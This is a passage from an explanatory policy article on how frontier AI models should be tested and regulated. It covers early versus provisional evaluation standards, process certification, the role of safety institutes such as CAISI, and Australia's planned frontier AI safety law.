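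None of this explains how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The body could shut those developers out of the US market, but people elsewhere could still download the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI. Chinese state media portrayed Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China.

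OpenAI's September proposal would require less of China, because a country can adopt a common way of measuring without submitting to an American regulator. But under the proposal, only that country's own law could stop a dangerous release.

### Would a standard freeze bad methods?

In 2023 and 2024 Amodei thought it was too early for binding rules, since nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He still writes that a company that gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements may well devote 95% of its compliance effort to ones that hardly matter, then discover that some of the biggest risks were never on the list. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, but it could rewrite that policy, whereas legislation is much harder to change.

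He changed his mind because the dangers had become clearer, particularly in hacking. That evidence doesn't improve the measurements, however, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is still "no settled science of frontier assessment".

An early standard could have done harm. If one had fixed the budget for hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens in mid-2025, evaluators would soon have badly understated what the best models could do, and a developer could have cited the low estimate as proof that it had tested properly.

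Having no standard also causes problems, as the widely varying scores in the Network's 2024 pilot showed. When every tester uses a different method, a developer can pick the most favorable result, and a government can't tell whether a new model is more dangerous or its testers tried harder.

Delaying standards doesn't stop companies and governments from using thresholds. Companies already apply their own, and Axios reports that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models. A provisional threshold that outsiders could criticise seems better than one that officials improvise.

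The damage an early standard does depends largely on how quickly it can be revised. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would rise by about 56% between quarterly revisions, far less than it would during an ISO project. But if the tests change every quarter, evaluators can't compare scores from different quarters unless they keep some tasks in common or rerun older models.

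### Process first, thresholds later

Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring before certifying particular results. They also suggest stating that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. A first standard could require margins of error, full logs and the other reporting practices that evaluators already understand well. These requirements would still apply if the tests changed, and the reports would supply much of the evidence needed to set thresholds later.

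The risk of standardizing process first is that thresholds never follow, and in the Network they have not so far. Companies may be happy to stop at process, since a threshold could prevent a launch. A standard could guard against this by setting a date by which each area of danger must have provisional thresholds, and an expiry date for each threshold.

Having several teams test the same model would show whether the methods are ready for binding standards. In the 2024 pilot, the gap between the institutes' mathematics scores shrank to 1.6 points after Singapore corrected its software, but school mathematics is much simpler to test than hacking or laboratory work. If teams testing those harder subjects under one written protocol still disagreed about whether a model crossed a threshold, it would be too early to make that threshold binding. The argument for waiting would be much weaker if the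 teams agreed and newer tests a year later did not overturn their verdicts.

### Where the institutes would fit

Hassabis's body would work with "appropriate federal agencies" and the national laboratories. His essay doesn't mention CAISI, which could run the tests that need classified information or lose its role to a better-funded rival. The planned private authority could operate without any institute. In that case, an institute would be most useful as a check, testing some of the same models and publishing any disagreement.

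Under Anthropic's framework, a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace private ones. CAISI would need many times its current staff and funding to do this. OpenAI's September proposal gives the institutes the central role, with CAISI as coordinator. It therefore depends on CAISI keeping its partners' trust while the White House decides what CAISI may publish. If each company chose its own safeguards, as Zuckerberg prefers, the institutes would be one group of invited evaluators among many.

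Australia plans to separate the technical work from enforcement. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The institute could then update its methods without also deciding whom to punish, and the regulator would have powers that no voluntary network has. The government has not yet said which companies and models the law will cover, or when it will start.
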